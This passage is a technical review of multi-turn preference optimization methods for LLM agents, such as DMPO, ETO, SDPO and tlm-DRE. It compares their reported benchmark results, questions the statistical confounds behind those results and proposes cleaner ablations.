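DMPO is ahead in eight of the ten comparisons and behind on the seen ALFWorld tasks with both models. The average gain is 0.006. ALFWorld rewards are all or nothing, so the drop from 0.474 to 0.433 amounts to about six tasks out of 140, and the rise from 0.540 to 0.550 to about one out of 134. The reported spread across seeds is at most 0.015, but it doesn't include the luck of which tasks ended up in the test set. For a success rate near 0.45 on 140 tasks, that adds a standard error of about 0.04. (The difference between two agents tested on the same tasks is usually less noisy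 than this.)

With Llama, both ALFWorld results are also well below the 0.600 and 0.672 that Song and colleagues reported for the same model after fine-tuning alone. Shi and colleagues give no fine-tuned baseline for ALFWorld, but training on the noisy pairs seems to have made this agent worse with either loss.

In the clean setting, they report results for Llama on two of the tasks. The last row below is from the original ETO paper.

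| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert runs | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| ETO, new run | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |
| ETO, original run | 0.674 | 0.738 | 0.650 |

DMPO beats the new ETO run by 0.039 on the seen ScienceWorld tasks and by almost nothing elsewhere. The new and original ETO runs differ by more than that on ScienceWorld, and the original run beat DMPO on both ScienceWorld test sets. The fine-tuned starting models also differed, scoring 0.674 on the seen tasks in the original paper and 0.568 here.

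This comparison may also change more than the loss. ETO collects new failures after each round of training, and Shi and colleagues describe their baseline that way, but they do not state whether it used the filtered pairs or how they chose β for DPO and ETO. DMPO had 90 possible combinations of β and γ, and the paper lists training and test tasks but no validation set. If all 90 settings were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best score would be expected to exceed the average by about 0.025, which is as large as most of the gains in the two tables.

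Filtering the rejected runs mattered more than the choice of loss. Moving from the noisy to the clean setting raised the scores of DMPO with Llama by 0.035 on WebShop, 0.105 on the seen ScienceWorld tasks and 0.033 on the unseen ones.

Shi and colleagues also compared DMPO-trained and DPO-trained models on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions with a follow-up turn. On the follow-ups, the DMPO model won 28.8% of comparisons and lost 12.5% after training on ScienceWorld, won 23.8% and lost 6.2% after ALFWorld, and won 26.3% and lost 20% after WebShop, with the rest tied. DMPO may have harmed general ability less than DPO did, but without scores for the models before preference training, one can't tell whether either loss improved it.

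### Noise in the late turns

Two further experiments were meant to show why DMPO works. In the first, Shi and colleagues varied γ on WebShop. Both models did best with a small γ in the noisy setting and a larger one in the clean setting. They argue that a small γ reduces the weight of later turns, where the noisy runs are worst, while the later turns of good rejected runs are also useful for training.

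That explanation is plausible, and it does not involve the partition function. In their derivation β log Z cancels at every value of γ, so a leftover normalizer cannot explain why one value works better on noisy data and another on clean data.

The second experiment used Mistral on ScienceWorld in the noisy setting. The researchers split the rejected runs by length into three groups with equal numbers of pairs, and trained on each group separately. DPO's performance fell quickly as the rejected runs got longer, whereas DMPO's held up. The researchers credit length normalization, but longer noisy runs also contain more repeated or meaningless turns, which DPO weights fully and DMPO weights only a little.

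A calculation, not taken from a source, can separate the effect of the discount from that of the normalization. It uses a 10-turn expert run and a failed run that gets stuck and continues for 40 turns, with γ = 0.9. The table compares four ways of weighting the log-ratios, before multiplying by β.

| Weighting | Total weight, 10-turn winner | Total weight, 40-turn loser | Share of loser's weight after its tenth turn |
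|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted (trajectory-level DPO) | 10 | 40 | 75% |
| γ^t (discounted soft Q-function loss) | 6.5 | 9.9 | 34% |
| φ (DMPO) | 4.6 | 9.4 | 31% |
| Average over turns | 1 | 1 | 75% |

Discounting alone cuts the share of the late turns from 75% to 34%, and DMPO's normalization lowers it by another three points. The normalization also makes the total weights less equal, raising the loser's from 1.5 times the winner's with γ^t to twice the winner's with φ. At γ = 0.5, the γ^t and φ weights differ by less than 0.001 at every turn in runs of ten turns or more. If a small γ was also best in the length experiment, the loss that did well there was almost identical to the discounted loss from the soft Q-function derivation, which has no length normalization.

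Shi and colleagues add one example from WebShop, where the agent must buy green velvet dining chairs for under $200. The DPO agent left the price out of its first step and bought chairs that were too expensive, earning a reward of 0.33. The DMPO agent mentioned the price at the start and earned 1.0. This fits the idea that DMPO strengthens early turns, though the DMPO agent wrongly described a $173.99 set as slightly over budget before buying it.

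### The same conversations with two losses

Kong, Ma and colleagues, who proposed SDPO, compared the losses more cleanly on SOTOPIA, the benchmark of conversations between characters with private goals. They trained ETO and DMPO on the same pairs of complete conversations. GPT-4o then rated how well the agents achieved their goals, from 0 to 10, and the relationship between the characters, from −5 to 5. The average below covers both ratings with three partners: a copy of the agent, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All rows after the first start from the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

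| Training | Average, all scenarios | Average, hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 5.16 | 3.86 |
| DPO on one turn | 5.34 | 4.23 |
| ETO | 5.45 | 4.20 |
| DMPO | 5.43 | 4.11 |
| SDPO | 5.63 | 4.44 |

ETO and DMPO are almost tied overall. When Kong and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral, the order reversed, but the gap was just as small. DMPO's goal score was 8.34 with a copy of itself and 7.97 with GPT-4o, against 8.30 and 7.94 for ETO. On the hard subset, both scored lower than ordinary DPO applied to the one turn where the conversations diverge. Differences of a few hundredths mean little, because each figure comes from a single test run with randomly sampled messages.

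If a leftover normalizer seriously damaged the summed loss, DMPO should have had a clear lead here. But Kong and colleagues don't report their γ, and their printed weights lack the factor γ^t. If their code matches the printed formula, a small γ would have made their DMPO nearly the same as ETO, and a tie would be expected.

SDPO's lead can't be credited to its loss, because its training pairs also differ. They are segments of conversations that branch at a faulty turn, whereas ETO and DMPO learn from new conversations sampled from the first message. With five attempts per task, the best new conversation had an average goal score of 8.78, compared with 8.62 for the best continuation from the faulty turn. Branching alone doesn't seem to explain SDPO's lead either. In the segment-length ablation, training on everything after the faulty turn gave goal scores slightly below the 8.29 and 8.02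 that ETO reached with complete conversations, and the gain came when the researchers trimmed the conversations to the segments that mattered.

SDPO agents also took more turns per conversation than ETO agents, about 10.8 against 10.2. Kong and colleagues tested whether the extra turns explained SDPO's better results by ending conversations when the agent reached ten turns. SDPO still did better than the other multi-turn methods.

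### Weighting turns by confidence

Zhao and colleagues weight turns by the model's confidence in them instead of by position. Their method, tlm-DRE (turn-level multiscale density ratio estimation), is based on the observation that most turns in a failed run can be correct. In one of their examples, the first nine turns are correct and the tenth sends the agent the wrong way. They found that the fine-tuned model tends to have low confidence at turns like the tenth.

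The method computes the fine-tuned model's average log-probability per token for each turn and converts it back to a probability. Turns with a probability above 0.9 get a weight of 0.2, and the others get a weight of 1. The method then raises each turn's probability ratio between the trained model and the reference policy to the power of that turn's weight.

The loss comes from imitation learning and does not use the Bradley–Terry model, so it has no difference of rewards in which a normalizer must cancel. One term raises the log-ratios of the expert's turns, and another penalizes the product of the weighted ratios over the failed run. That product cannot fall below zero, so, unlike in DPO, the downward pressure fades once the failed run becomes unlikely.

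Their main table puts the new method beside earlier ones, all with Llama-2-7B. Scores are average rewards out of 100.

| Training | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 60.0 | 67.2 | 56.8 | 56.0 |
| ETO | 68.6 | 72.4 | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| DMPO | 43.3 | 55.0 | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| tlm-DRE | 70.0 | 72.6 | 71.4 | 61.2 |

The ALFWorld rows for DMPO and ETO aren't comparable, although they make DMPO look much worse. DMPO's 43.3 and 55.0 match its results in the noisy setting, where plain DPO scored 47.4 and 54.0. ETO's 68.6 and 72.4 match the original ETO paper, which did not select noisy failures in this way. On the same noisy pairs, DMPO was about four points behind DPO on one test set and one point ahead on the other.

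The ScienceWorld columns have a different problem. Both rows match the clean-setting results in Shi and colleagues' paper, which include their own rerun of ETO. The original ETO scores of 73.8 and 65.0 would have been higher than every other score in their columns, including tlm-DRE's.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B are more informative, because they also tested the turn weights and the new loss separately.

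| Training | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 75.0 | 86.6 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| DPO with turn weights | 74.8 | 87.3 | 72.3 | 63.4 |
| New loss, no turn weights | 75.0 | 89.3 | 72.3 | 63.9 |
| tlm-DRE | 75.5 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 64.5 |

Adding turn weights to DPO raised the score by 3.2 points on one test set and changed it by less than a point on the others. The reported spread across runs was between 0.5 and 1.5 points, with none reported for ETO. The number of runs is five in the caption but three in the appendix. The researchers chose the weight of 0.2 after trying four values. They did not train DMPO on Qwen. On HotpotQA, which requires searching for several facts to answer a question, tlm-DRE with Llama gave an exactly correct answer 33.8% of the time, compared with 26.4% for DPO and 27.8% for fine-tuning.

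These weights change what DPO optimizes because they depend on the action the model took. The experiment is evidence that uneven weights can help on finite data, but it is not evidence that they correct an error in the summed loss.

### An ablation on the same pairs

Jung and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of DMPO's weights. They trained Llama 3 8B on the same 16,794 pairs of their tool-use dialogues with several versions of the loss. One version has no weights. Another uses φ, again printed without γ^t. A third uses ψ, which is φ divided by its total, so that the weights for each dialogue sum to one. They also tried subtracting a fixed margin ρ from the score difference, so that the preferred dialogue has to outscore the rejected one by more.

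The tests come from FunctionChat-Bench, a Korean benchmark. "Slot" measures how often the model correctly asks for missing details, and "relevance" measures how often it correctly declines because no tool fits.

| Loss | Slot | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.639 | 0.826 |
| No weights | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| φ | 0.778 | 0.870 |
| φ/ψ | 0.833 | 0.870 |
| φ with margin | 0.778 | 0.913 |
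| φ/ψ with margin | 0.917 | 0.913 |

DMPO's weights alone made almost no difference. The slot score fell from 0.806 to 0.778, but all the slot scores are multiples of 1/36, which suggests 36 test cases, so the drop would be a single answer. Jung and colleagues suggest that the benchmark hides any benefit, because it supplies the correct conversation up to each turn and grades only that turn. An early mistake therefore can't affect later turns, so giving early turns more weight helps less.

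Dividing by ψ helped more, especially together with the margin, where it gained five answers out of 36. Their explanation is that the preferred dialogue in the slot pairs is always longer, so its turns carry more total weight in the score. The model then separates the pair easily and stops learning from it. In the relevance pairs the rejected dialogue is longer, and dividing by ψ changed nothing.

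This account of training is reasonable, but dividing by ψ also shrinks every score, which has the same effect as lowering β. A fixed margin is then larger relative to the scores, which might be why the two changes work well together. The table does not list a separately tuned β for each version, and all the results come from single runs.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares all four weightings from the earlier table (unweighted, γ^t, φ and the average over turns) on the same pairs, with β tuned separately for each. Separate tuning is essential because using a single β would mix the effect of the weights with the effect of a weaker penalty. Huang and colleagues note that length normalization in DPO effectively lowers β. In the example with 10 and 40 turns, averaging divides β by 10 for the shorter trajectory and by 40 for the longer one.

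Comparing the unweighted loss with γ^t would measure the benefit of emphasizing early turns. Comparing γ^t with φ at the same γ would isolate the effect of DMPO's normalization, provided γ is high enough for the two to differ (about 0.9 or more for ten-turn runs). Averaging would test the effect of giving both trajectories equal total weight without emphasizing early turns. If a leftover normalizer is the problem, φ should beat γ^t, and by a wider margin when the trajectories differ more in length. If DMPO works by ignoring noisy endings, γ^t should do about as well as φ.

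Changing the position of the noise would test the second explanation directly. If that explanation is right, cutting off the repeated actions at the end of each failed run should remove most of DMPO's advantage, even if the lengths still differ. Putting the noise in the early turns should turn the advantage into a disadvantage, because DMPO weights those turns most heavily.

Other papers have tested discounting on its own, but in settings too different to fill the gap. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) applies a decay controlled by γ to the tokens of single replies, after finding that DPO changes the model's predictions most at the earliest tokens. *ProCredit* (2026) reports better results without a discount in reinforcement learning for agents, where raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased task completion by about 3, 10 and 13 points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. Its discount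 reduces a turn's credit according to how many turns follow it, so early turns in long runs lose the most and the agent learns to finish quickly. DMPO's discount instead reduces the weight of late turns.

A useful version of the experiment would also need larger test sets. If two agents get different results on a tenth of all tasks, detecting a true difference of 0.04 in success rate at two standard errors takes about 250 tasks, and detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 4,000. The test sets for WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld have between 134 and 241 tasks.
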